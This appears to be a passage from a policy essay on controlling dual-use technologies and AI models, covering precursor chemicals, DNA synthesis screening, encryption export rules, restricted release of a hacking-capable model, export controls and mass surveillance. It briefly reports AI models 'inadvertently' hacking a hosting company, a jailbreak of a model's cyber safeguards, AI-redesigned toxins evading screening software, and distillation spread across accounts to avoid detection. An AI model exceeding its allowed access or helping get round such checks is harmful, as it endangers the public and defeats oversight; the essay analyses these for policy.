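The United States, Canada, Mexico and China now control whole families of related chemicals, so that a small change to a molecule no longer takes it off the list. In March 2024 the UN's drug commission voted to list several relatives of known precursors, most of which nobody had yet detected. The EU is still adding individual substances, including nine that came under control on September 18, 2026, according to its drugs agency, EUDA (2026). Two European Parliament committees backed a broader reform in November by 85 votes to 4, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes tougher chemical rules to combat drug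 precursors in online trade* (2026). The reform would make online marketplaces check that sellers are authorized before listing their products.

### Chemicals with legal uses

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, defines a chemical weapon by its purpose, so its ban also covers newly invented poisons. Any toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its holder intends it for a use the treaty permits, such as industry, farming or medicine, and has an amount that fits that use.

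Inspections still depend on lists. Governments declare plants that handle listed chemicals above certain amounts, along with many other chemical plants. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) visit a sample of them, making roughly 240 industrial inspections in a normal year. Nearly 5,000 sites are eligible, so an average site might go twenty years between visits, though the riskiest sites are visited more often.

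By July 2023 the OPCW had verified the destruction of every declared stockpile, more than 72,000 tonnes. This is probably the biggest success of any control on common materials, though mainly with governments. In *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies*, Trager (2022) considers chemical and biological weapons easier to control than some newer weapons, because some powerful countries thought they had more effective weapons. He also argues that a ban can be useful even when countries violate it, since scientists can't work openly on a banned weapon.

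The Chemical Weapons Convention has been weakest against weapons that are also ordinary products or are missing from its lists of controlled chemicals. Syria joined in 2013 and gave up its declared arsenal, but OPCW investigators later concluded that its air force had dropped chlorine, which is used worldwide to treat water. The nerve agent that poisoned a former Russian spy in Salisbury, England, in 2018 was not on the lists, and members added related agents the following year.

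Exporting countries coordinate separately through the Australia Group. Australia convened it in 1985, after Iraq had used chemical weapons against Iran and bought some of the ingredients from Western companies. Its members, 42 countries and the EU, agree on which chemicals, equipment and pathogens need an export license. If one member refuses a sale, the others consult it before approving the same sale. The group has no treaty and no inspectors, and neither Russia nor China belongs to it.

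Nobody has a good measure of what the group has prevented, because a weapons program abandoned for lack of supplies leaves little trace. The group's rules also apply only at borders, so they did not hinder Aum Shinrikyo's purchases inside Japan.

### DNA made to order

A laboratory that needs a particular piece of DNA can send its sequence to a company, which makes the molecule and mails it to the lab. Companies that screen their orders compare each sequence with those of known pathogens and check that the customer has a legitimate reason to want it. An expert then reviews any match. Customers doing ordinary research barely notice the screening, so it burdens honest users much less than a ban would.

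Most gene synthesis companies voluntarily screen orders, but some don't, as Trager noted in 2022. Members of the main industry group, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, are often said to have about 80 percent of the world's capacity. That figure makes voluntary screening sound more effective than it is, because a malicious customer needs only one company that will fill the order.

The same problem arises even if every company screens. Suppose each of ten companies independently catches 90 percent of dangerous orders. A customer who can try all ten has a chance of

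*1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65 percent*

of getting the DNA from at least one. If the first company to refuse an order also warned the police and the other nine, the chance would be only 10 percent. Sharing refusals could therefore matter more than making each company's check slightly better.

Tests suggest that 90 percent is optimistic. Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt of MIT ordered disguised pieces of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 companies, with the FBI's approval, and 36 shipped them. Assembling the pieces into a working virus would have taken considerable skill, but the companies were supposed to notice what they were. In 2025 a team led by Microsoft researchers found that AI could redesign toxins and viral proteins so that some screening software missed them. After the developers updated their software, it flagged about 97 percent of the designs that seemed most likely to work. The team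 ran this test entirely on computers, so it doesn't show how many of the designs would have been harmful.

At the start of 2026, neither US nor EU law required every seller of synthetic DNA to screen orders. A 2024 US policy would have required federally funded researchers to buy only from companies that did. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the policy within 90 days, and they missed the deadline. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed compulsory screening as part of a biotechnology law. Britain had issued voluntary guidance in 2024.

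Trager recommends mandatory rules worldwide and expects DNA printing to become cheaper and more widely available. Some laboratories already have benchtop machines that make short pieces of DNA. They don't have to order that DNA from a company, so the machine's manufacturer would have to build the screening into it.

### Encryption software

Encryption turns a message into code that only someone with the right key can read. Before the 1970s it was almost entirely a government business. Then academics invented public-key cryptography, which lets strangers communicate secretly without first agreeing on a key. The US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, worried that it would no longer be able to read its targets' messages.

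The NSA then tried and failed to get the National Science Foundation to stop funding cryptography research, according to *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a study for the research organization RAND. The agency also warned a professional society that a symposium on cryptography would break arms-export rules. After bad publicity and hearings in Congress, the NSA began discussing the problem publicly with universities in 1979. They agreed on a limited security review of cryptography research, and Vermeer credits this consensus for the early success of the controls.

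For the next two decades, the United States treated encryption products as munitions and restricted exports of the stronger ones. Strength depends largely on the length of the key, because each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. For much of the 1990s, the usual limit for exported software was 40 bits. A computer that tested a billion keys a second could try every 40-bit key in

*2⁴⁰ / 10⁹ ≈ 1,100 seconds*

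or about 18 minutes. Trying every 128-bit key at the same speed would take about 10²² years. Yet a program with a 128-bit key costs its user hardly any more than one with a 40-bit key. A foreign programmer who knew the published methods could write the strong version without buying anything from an American company.

The government opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released encryption software, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan write in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. It also proposed that products include a way for officials to read private messages. Protesters printed the source code of the RSA encryption method on T-shirts.

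Meanwhile banks, online shops and hospitals had come to need strong encryption. In 1996 a National Academies report concluded that the advantages of wider use outweighed the disadvantages. Legislation and court cases over free speech weakened the controls further, and within a few years the government had dropped most of them.

Vermeer thinks the controls very likely slowed the worldwide spread of strong encryption. But motivated users, probably the ones the NSA cared about most, could still get it. American software companies lost sales to foreign competitors. Products kept weak "export-grade" options for years, and in 2015 security officials were still warning about attacks that exploited them. In Anderljung and Hazell's terms, the policy stopped a large share of legitimate use and a small share of the use it was meant to prevent.

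### Instructions for making bombs

In April 1995 a truck bomb made with fertilizer killed 168 people in Oklahoma City. Senator Dianne Feinstein responded with a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making information on the internet. Kapoor and Narayanan note that the version Congress eventually passed applied only to people who knowingly helped someone commit a crime.

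Congress asked the Justice Department to study the availability of bomb-making instructions, and in 1997 the department reported that they were easy to find in libraries and bookshops as well as online. A broad ban would therefore have restricted much speech without making the information scarce, and it would probably have violated the First Amendment. In 1999 Congress passed a narrower law that lets prosecutors charge someone who coaches a bomber but doesn't remove manuals posted publicly.

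The EU is now considering a broader law that would cover digital blueprints for 3D-printed guns. A February 2026 proposal covers their illicit creation, acquisition, possession and sharing, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission submitted proposal for Directive on trafficking of illicit firearms* (2026). Member states agreed on their negotiating position on December 4, The Brussels Times reported in *EU eyes tougher fight against firearms trafficking, targeting 3D-printed weapons* (2026). A blueprint resembles model weights more closely than a bomb manual does, because a machine can carry out most of its instructions.

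### RAND's four technologies

Vermeer compares encryption with nuclear technology, the internet and genetic engineering. He asks whether each posed serious risks, had both civilian and military uses, was hard to develop, and depended on physical components a government could control. Nuclear technology had all four features. Encryption was risky and had both kinds of use, but it was easy to develop and had no such physical component. The early internet depended on controllable equipment, but it seemed to pose little danger.

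Genetic engineering is the most interesting case because it was risky and fairly easy to develop, yet researchers restrained themselves. In the early 1970s, biologists worried that combining DNA from different organisms might create microbes that cause cancer. They stopped certain experiments until they agreed on safety rules at a 1975 conference at Asilomar, California. By Vermeer's account, university and industry laboratories all observed the pause. He attributes this to a small research community that agreed on the danger, and to trusted scientific bodies that turned the agreement into guidelines.

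That restraint was weaker by 2018, when a Chinese scientist announced that he had created the first gene-edited babies, for which a court later sentenced him to three years in prison. Other researchers had known about the work and hadn't stopped it. By then, more people and commercial interests were involved, and the dispute was about ethics as well as safety. Professional norms work on people who care what their colleagues think. They might persuade an AI developer not to publish a dangerous model, but they are unlikely to restrain someone in Bostrom's apocalyptic residual.

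For AI that is dangerous but easy to develop, Vermeer prefers the approach taken to genetic engineering over the one taken to encryption. He warns policymakers against relying heavily on control over software or model weights. This warning is convincing for weights that are already public but less convincing for weights that are still secret, because the NSA was trying to suppress methods that outsiders had discovered and wanted to publish, whereas an AI company can guard a file that only it has. Vermeer also thinks the spread of encryption probably posed smaller security risks than those now being considered for AI. Controls that were not justified for encryption could therefore be justified for a few dangerous models.

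### What an open-weight model has in common with them

The more successful controls apply to things with few sellers, who keep records of their buyers. These controls also leave honest users a way to get what they need, such as a license or a weaker product. Someone who obtains the material usually still has to complete a difficult step before they can hurt anyone.

| What governments try to control | Few sellers? | Records of buyers? | An alternative for honest users? | A hard step left? |
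|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explosives precursors | No, many shops | For some sales | Often a weaker product | Some, but amateurs have managed it |
| Drug precursors | Thousands of licensed companies | Yes | A license | Little for an experienced chemist |
| Listed weapons chemicals | Fairly few | Yes | Declared, permitted use | Making and spreading the weapon |
| DNA orders | Fairly few | Yes | Most orders pass screening | Making a working pathogen |
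| Strong encryption | No | No | Only weak versions | None |
| Bomb instructions | No | No | Not under a broad ban | Getting materials and building the bomb |
| Open-weight AI model | Few developers, but anyone can copy it | Not reliably | Often a hosted model | Depends on the attack |

Relatively few companies can train a leading AI model, so a government could require each of them to test a new one before release. Once a developer publishes an open-weight model, everyone who downloads it can supply it to others. A website could ask for identification before a download, but its records would cover only the first recipients. A fertilizer dealer has to order more when stock runs out, which gives the authorities repeated chances to notice the sales, but someone who shares a model never has to restock.

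If governments restricted open weights, many honest users could switch to a model on a company's servers. Some could not, including researchers who need to modify the weights and hospitals that can't send patient records to an outside company. Others could switch but would pay more. In the AISI comparison, the closed model cost about 45 times as much per task as DeepSeek's open-weight one. Businesses that depend on cheap open models would oppose restrictions, much as banks and software companies opposed the encryption rules, and the opposition will grow as more businesses build products on those models.

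After someone downloads a model, the steps that remain difficult depend on the attack. Someone with biological advice still has to order materials, and supplier checks apply regardless of which model or textbook the advice came from. A government worried about open-weight models that can give detailed biological advice would probably gain more by making DNA screening compulsory than by trying to remove those models from the internet.

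Cyberattacks offer fewer such opportunities. An attacker may still have to find a target, get past its defenses and avoid detection, but none of this requires ordering a controlled material from a supplier who could become suspicious.

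## What restricting access to AI models has achieved

An AI company that keeps its weights secret has more control over its customers than a fertilizer dealer does. Companies began relying heavily on this control in 2026, when their models became good enough at hacking to be dangerous.

### Claude Mythos Preview

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it would not offer to the public. The model had found thousands of serious security flaws that the software's developers didn't know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes three examples that developers had already fixed. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another had gone unnoticed for 16 years in the video program FFmpeg,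 in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. The third was a set of flaws in Linux that together let an ordinary user take complete control of the machine.

Anthropic expected such skills to spread soon, perhaps to people who would not use them safely. It therefore gave the model first to organizations that maintain important software, so they could find and fix flaws before attackers had similar tools. The program, Project Glasswing, launched with eleven outside partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organizations got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

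For many flaws that were still unfixed, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the full description. Nobody can work out the flaw from the hash, but once Anthropic publishes the description, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the company had the same description in April.

IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* calls this arrangement "differential access". Unlike nonproliferation, differential access is based on the assumption that the capability will spread, and is meant to make it less useful by the time it does.

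The size of the partners' head start depends on how far ahead Mythos Preview was. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cybersecurity tests into one index and found the model about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. The tests mostly measured exploitation, which means turning a known flaw into a working attack. In one network attack simulated by the UK's AI Security Institute, the model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, and no other model had succeeded. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* likewise reports a significant improvement on multi-step attacks.

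Epoch AI was less sure that the model was much better at finding flaws. The number of serious flaws recorded at 21 notable organizations was above the 2025 level, by 142 percent in April and 262 percent in May. But Glasswing paid for a lot of searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. In curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead developer saw no evidence that the model did better than the tools the maintainers had used before.

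Skeptics also pointed out that OpenAI had launched GPT-5.5, which got similar scores on several tests, without causing a catastrophe. Epoch AI replied that some of those comparisons used an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview, and that others used tests too easy to show a difference between the models. On Epoch's own index, GPT-5.5 was only about three months ahead of the trend. Even so, its release meant that part of what Anthropic was withholding was available elsewhere.

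On June 9, nine weeks after the announcement, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public. Its safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model, according to the company's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

### Vetting the customers

A safeguard against hacking misuse has to separate attackers from security professionals who ask for the same things. Suppose 100,000 customers ask for help with hacking tasks and 100 of them are criminals. A filter that blocks 95 percent of the criminals and 2 percent of everyone else will block 95 criminals and about 2,000 honest customers. Loosening the filter for everyone would help the honest customers but also let more criminals through. An AI company can instead check who its customers are and loosen the filter only for those it trusts.

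In October 2026, Anthropic expanded its Cyber Verification Program to three levels of access. Security teams apply for the level that suits their work, and Glasswing members moved into the "Specialized Access" level. OpenAI took a similar approach to Astra, a model whose hacking ability it rated "critical". It planned to release the model broadly but limit the strongest cyber capabilities to trusted testers at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

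Vetting works better against outsiders than insiders. The researcher whom investigators blamed for the 2001 anthrax letters would have passed most identity checks, since he worked on biological defense. Unlike stolen anthrax, a hosted model at least leaves a record of what a trusted user did with it.

By November, Anthropic no longer considered its safeguards good enough for its next models. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved. It had also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, though Amodei said no incident had prompted this delay. The release pause doesn't affect models Anthropic has already released or anything its competitors sell.

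### Keeping a mathematical discovery secret

The companies have also had to decide what to do with dangerous knowledge that their models produce. In July 2026 Anthropic published some of it in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*. The paper described an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, and another on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither attack affected systems in use, so other researchers could study them with little danger to the public.

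The next discoveries did affect systems in use. Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement on December 5 that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The companies had reported the weaknesses to the US government and restricted access to the findings, and they would not publish their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries. They saw no immediate threat to the public. The remedy is to switch to post-quantum cryptography, which relies on different mathematics. Both companies had planned to finish their own switch in several years and now aim for the first half of 2027.

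The government reportedly wanted this research paused as well as kept secret. According to a *New York Times* account summarized by Faisal (2026) in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, the National Security Agency (NSA) asked OpenAI and Anthropic to stop the research and limit any further work to a small team that coordinated with the agency. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, also reported that the administration had asked for a pause, but could not establish whether every company agreed. Intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work. The joint statement announced no pause, and by December 8 the NSA was disputing the reports, according to Barrett (2026), in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*.

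Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT cryptographer and Turing Award winner, supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues that people trust a cryptographic system because many experts have tried and failed to break it, and that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or a few laboratories. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but the argument is standard in her field. It also fits the fact that two companies separately made discoveries of this kind within months of each other.

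Secrecy could still be useful for a while. VandeHei reports that the companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. If so, a thief who stole the method would still need that computing power, which is scarce. But secrecy protects only the organizations that use the time to switch encryption methods. An eavesdropper can record encrypted messages now and decrypt them years later, so a bank that switches in 2030 will not protect the messages it sent in 2026.

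### Resale and distillation

Someone an AI company would reject can buy access from a customer it has accepted. In November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported that attackers were using cheap open models or illicitly resold access to other models, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The company sees only the account holder's identity. It can look for signs of sharing, such as requests at all hours on unrelated subjects, but a business with many employees may look similar.

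Distillation, training one model on another's answers, copies some of the other model's capability. In September, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of doing this on an "industrial scale", The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...* (2026). In talks that July, Chinese officials had already defended distillation as a standard technique, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (2026).

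Distillation isn't illegal in itself, and developers everywhere use it, often to make small versions of their own models. But OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict customers from using it to build competing models. Accounts differ on how much it has helped Chinese developers. One American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American models, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Training the same model with and without the American models' answers could help settle the question, but nobody outside the Chinese companies has their training data.

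Distillation is difficult to detect because a distiller can spread requests across many accounts. Someone who wants 10 million answers and controls 10,000 accounts needs only 1,000 answers from each, which a busy programmer might use in a few weeks. Refusing dangerous requests doesn't fully solve the problem either. Anthropic attributes Mythos Preview's hacking ability to its general skill at programming and reasoning, so a distiller who collects only harmless programming answers may still end up with a model that is better at hacking.

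### Export controls on models

A company that publishes its models' weights gives up even these imperfect controls, as CNAS (2024) pointed out. Governments have tried to control models through export law, with more effect on hosted models than on published ones.

In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued a rule requiring a license to export the weights of the most advanced closed models. The rule exempted any model whose weights were already public. The department explained that the benefits of letting developers publish without a license "currently outweigh the risks". The rule also exempted closed models less powerful than the strongest open one, so each stronger open model, wherever it came from, would have exempted more closed models. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, just before companies had to comply.

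The government then applied export controls directly to two models. On June 12, 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5, the Commerce Department told the company it needed a license to give any foreign national access to Fable 5 or the more capable Mythos 5. According to Fortune (2026), this included foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's noncitizen employees. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*).

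Officials worried about a possible "jailbreak", a way around Fable 5's safeguards on cyber tasks. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it had not received detailed written support for the government's position. By July 1 the company had restored access to Fable 5. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) calls this a "fragile truce".

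The day after the order, China's Z.ai released the open-weight model GLM-5.2, promoting it as a model any business could download and run anywhere. Lawfare describes the release as the market's reply, although Z.ai almost certainly began preparing it before the order. The order reduced access to the American models for both security teams and attackers, but either group could download a substitute.

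Export controls can keep a company from publishing a model, restrict foreigners' use of hosted models, and limit sales of the chips needed to run many copies. Khawam therefore argues that they can work at the right choke points. But they can't retrieve published weights or stop people from copying them, and an American order has little power over a Chinese publisher. Just Security concedes that controls may buy time but argues that they can't determine who leads in AI when developers around the world share and adapt open models.

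China may restrict its own exports too. In October its government proposed adding 23 AI technologies to its list of controlled exports. According to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026), the draft would prohibit exports of technology for generating malicious code and restrict exports of technology for finding security flaws. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the rules would apply when a company deploys a model containing restricted technology abroad, but not when foreign customers use a model through the company's servers. The American order of June, by contrast, restricted access through Anthropic's servers.

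The Chinese design makes more sense for preventing misuse, since a company can supervise a hosted model, but that doesn't seem to be its main purpose. In *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), from the state-run newspaper Global Times, analysts emphasize national security and keeping core technology in China. How much the draft would reduce misuse depends on whether officials treat publishing weights online as an export, and GLM-5.3 is already public either way.

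### Why some developers are closing their models

Safety is one reason to stop publishing weights. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* quotes an assessment that a Meta model exceeded a "high risk" threshold before safeguards and was "not suitable for open sourcing" in its current form. Many other developers had built on Meta's earlier open models and may now have to look elsewhere. Closing a model also makes commercial sense, because competitors can't run it for their own customers and the developer can charge for every use. Since safety and commercial interest can both lead to the same decision, it is hard to tell how much each one counts.

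Chinese developers have had commercial reasons to publish their models' weights. Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, argues that they give away the weights to sell related products and services, much as Huawei built up foreign customers' dependence on its telecom equipment. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 on July 27, eleven days after announcing the model. Chinese developers may become less open if Beijing adopts strict export rules, and CNAS saw the October draft as a potential shift away from Beijing's long support for open weights.

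American opponents of restrictions fear that they would lead other countries to build on Chinese models. Brookings calls policies that impede open-weight developers the greatest single potential threat to American leadership in AI. An open letter that Microsoft (2026) posted in August argues similarly and adds that people can inspect open models and run them on their own infrastructure. Security is another argument for openness, because a small hospital or volunteer project can use an open model to search its software for flaws without first convincing a company that it deserves access.

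These are good reasons to keep most models open. They apply less to the few models that would substantially help an attacker, since a country can lead in open models without publishing every one. But one country's restrictions won't keep such models off the internet if a developer in another country publishes an equally dangerous one.

### Legal powers to stop a release

The June order showed that the American government can shut down a model within hours. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein objects that no coherent legal framework governs when it should do so, according to Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026). VandeHei reports that the NSA also examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He likens this to a secret regulatory regime.

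The European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission require developers to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, but developers generally don't need approval before release. China makes companies register many generative AI services before offering them to the public, though largely to control political content.

Anthropic has been circulating its own bill in the US Congress, and *Politico* published a confidential draft on October 16. Under the draft, the government could have blocked a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Model evaluators would not have needed a license, and the bill would have overridden some state laws. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic replied that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would rewrite it, according to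 The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

| Power | Status | Main limitation for preventing misuse |
|---|---|---|
| US export order | Used in June 2026 | Can't retrieve published weights |
| EU power to require a recall | In force | Can't retrieve them either |
| Chinese registration of AI services | In force | Concerns services in China |
| China's new export list | Draft | May not cover publishing weights |
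| Anthropic's bill | Draft, under revision | Government must prove imminent catastrophe |

A court could protect companies from orders based on weak evidence, such as the one Anthropic thought it had received in June. But whether a catastrophe is "imminent" is a poor test for misuse. Suppose that publishing a model would raise the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack from 1 percent to 2 percent. That is a large risk to accept for one product, yet the government could hardly show that a catastrophe was about to happen. By the time it could, thousands of people might have the weights. A law could reasonably require strong evidence to shut down a hosted model, which the company can switch back on if the government was wrong, and weaker evidence to delay the publication of weights.

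### How much time restriction gained

Project Glasswing is the access restriction most likely to have gained useful time. Its members had Mythos Preview for nine weeks before the public got Fable 5 with safeguards, and for about 20 weeks before Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, an open model that Anthropic's researchers consider similarly capable, on August 28. Some members had started using Mythos Preview several weeks before the April announcement.

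| Restriction | Who gained time | How much |
|---|---|---|
| Project Glasswing | About 50 organizations and the users of their software | Up to about 20 weeks |
| June export order | No clear beneficiary | Less than three weeks |
| Z.ai's delay in publishing GLM-5.3's weights | Anyone fixing flaws | Two weeks |
| Anthropic's training delay | Everyone, slightly | An estimated 2–3 days |
| Secrecy about cryptographic weaknesses | Organizations still switching their encryption | Unknown |

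The 20 weeks are an upper limit on what the restriction added. Attackers could already use other capable models, and Anthropic could have banned some attackers even if it had released Mythos Preview to everyone in April. The benefit also depended on how the members used the time, because finding a flaw protects nobody until someone fixes it.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. One company's delay has less effect on the world when its competitors keep going. The estimate doesn't include what Anthropic might gain by improving its own safeguards during the delay.

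On August 27, the day before GLM-5.3's weights became public, OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 other companies warned that organizations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026).

None of this establishes that restriction prevented an attack. AI-assisted attacks increased in the months after GLM-5.3 came out, but attackers also had better tools and more resold access, so the timing is weak evidence. For a more direct test, researchers could take the flaws that Glasswing members fixed before August 28, give GLM-5.3 the unfixed versions of the software without hints, and count how many of the flaws it finds.

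Suppose members fixed 1,000 flaws in time and GLM-5.3 could find 300 of them. If attackers normally exploit one flaw in a hundred, early access would have stopped them from exploiting about three of those 300. That could still be well worth the effort if one of the three was in a power grid or a widely used browser. The test would also need a comparison with older models, to exclude flaws that members would have found and fixed without early access to Mythos Preview.

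### Companies and governments as gatekeepers

Anthropic could act quickly in April, without waiting for a law, because it already controlled the model and knew what it could do. But it also chose who benefited, including Amazon and Google, both investors in Anthropic, and JPMorganChase, the only bank among the launch partners. Their competitors had no public rules to appeal to. Anthropic and OpenAI are preparing to sell shares to the public, according to Axios. This gives them reasons both to look responsible and to sell their best models widely.

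A company may also fail to control its own model. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that in July, OpenAI models inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. OpenAI later said it could have reacted sooner. Vetting customers would not have helped, because the attack didn't come from a customer.

A government can impose the same rule on every company in its territory, including those that would rather not cooperate. It may also know about threats that companies don't. VandeHei considers the NSA the only federal agency with the skills and staff to test the best models and handle an encryption emergency. But the NSA has its own conflict of interest, as its 1970s campaign against academic cryptography showed. It breaks other countries' codes as well as protecting American ones, so a weakness that threatens banks could also help it eavesdrop.

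The June order was quick and binding, but so broad that it also took the model away from defenders. Glasswing was much better targeted, but it bound only one company. IAPS wants policymakers to treat these capabilities as an urgent national security risk, and Anthropic suggests that an independent body with public and private members might eventually take over such work. That body could publish its criteria, hear appeals from organizations a company had turned away, and withhold details that would help attackers. It would still need a government's authority to stop a company that refused to take part, and agreement between governments to stop one abroad.

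## Monitoring people when nothing else can be controlled

Access controls stop working once anyone can download the model or buy the ingredients. What remains, Bostrom argues, is preventive policing, which means monitoring people closely enough to stop an attack before it happens. He gets there by ruling out the alternatives for a weapon as easy to make as his glass-and-battery bomb:

1. Governments can't remove the ingredients, which are already everywhere.
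2. Governments can't keep the method secret for long.
3. Punishment can't deter the people in the apocalyptic residual.
4. Civilization can't survive the attacks that these people would carry out.

If a weapon meets all four conditions, the police therefore have to intercept attackers while they are still preparing, but no known weapon clearly meets all four. Cyberattack tools come close to meeting the first three, yet society has survived every cyberattack so far. An engineered pathogen might meet the fourth, but an attacker still needs DNA and a laboratory. Whether a weapon meets the fourth condition can also change, since Bostrom counts a vulnerability as closed once protection against the weapon becomes affordable.

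He says that whether interception can work depends on how long preparation takes, how visible it is, and whether the police can tell it apart from activities they don't want to forbid. These factors differ considerably from one attack to another.

| Attack | How long does preparation take? | What could a watcher see? | Does it look innocent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarin, as Aum Shinrikyo made it | Months or years | Chemical purchases, equipment, buildings | Partly |
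| A pathogen | Weeks to years | Orders and laboratory work | Often, since it resembles ordinary biology |
| The glass-and-battery bomb | Perhaps minutes | Someone assembling household objects | Until the last step |
| A cyberattack | Hours to months | Text on a screen | Often, since it resembles security testing |

Bostrom thinks a state that made full use of existing surveillance technology could deal with a considerable share of easy weapons. These are probably mostly weapons used in slow, physical attacks.

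### The High-tech Panopticon

Bostrom illustrates the extreme case with a "High-tech Panopticon", a reference to Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison where a guard could see every inmate. Everyone would wear a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in several directions. The tag would constantly upload encrypted video and sound, and AI would classify what the wearer was doing from clues such as hand movements and nearby objects.

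If something looks suspicious, the feed goes to a "freedom officer" in a "patriot monitoring station". The officer can ask the wearer for an explanation or a better view, or send a drone or the police. People may take the tag off only in places with enough sensors of their own. Software blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces and names until they are needed for an investigation. AI and other people watch the officers for abuse. Bostrom chose the Orwellian names to remind readers of the full range of ways a government could use the system.

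He claims that if the price fell to about $140 per person per year, monitoring everyone would cost less than 1 percent of world GDP. When he published the paper in 2019, the world had about 7.7 billion people:

*7.7 billion × $140 ≈ $1.08 trillion*

Bostrom's claim depends on how world GDP is measured, which he doesn't specify. At market exchange rates, world output was roughly $88 trillion that year, so the system would have cost 1.2 percent of it. Adjusted for the lower prices in poorer countries, output was roughly $135 trillion and the share was 0.8 percent. The adjusted figure is appropriate for the officers' wages, but not for cameras and chips, which sell at world prices. By 2025, growth and inflation had raised output at market rates to about $117 trillion, so $140 for each of 8.2 billion people would have been just under 1 percent even by that measure.

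It is less clear that $140 would be enough, because the cost depends heavily on how often the AI refers wearers to a human officer. Suppose it refers each wearer once a month and a review takes five minutes. Reviews would then take an hour per person per year, or 8 billion hours in total, which would occupy four million full-time officers. At $20,000 each, they would cost $80 billion, a small part of the budget. If the AI referred each wearer once a day, it would take about 120 million officers, and their pay alone would be more than twice the budget.

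Bostrom thinks the system could save money by nearly eliminating many ordinary crimes. He can imagine it arriving gradually, as people accept more monitoring for convenience, or suddenly, after a disaster. AI has already sharply reduced the cost and labor of mass surveillance, according to *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026).

### A thousand innocent people for every attacker

Attackers are so rare that even a very accurate system would mostly flag innocent people. Under the earlier assumption of one attacker per million people, there are 8,000 attackers among 8 billion people. A system that wrongly flags 0.1 percent of innocent people would flag about 8 million of them. Even if it also flagged every attacker, only about one in 1,000 flagged people would be an attacker.

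This assumes that the system judges each person once. If it judged each person every day, with the same error rate and independent errors, it would flag about 31 percent of innocent people at least once in a year.

Bostrom expects that if a few great cities were destroyed, the public would strongly support jailing a hundred innocent people for every genuine plotter. Even that ratio would require a false-alarm rate of 0.01 percent and would send 800,000 innocent people to prison. He also mentions locking up anyone who appears to have more than a 1 percent chance of trying to destroy a city. The average person flagged in the example is well below that threshold.

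The system also has to catch nearly every attacker, and making it more sensitive would normally cause more false alarms, because it would flag more innocent behavior.

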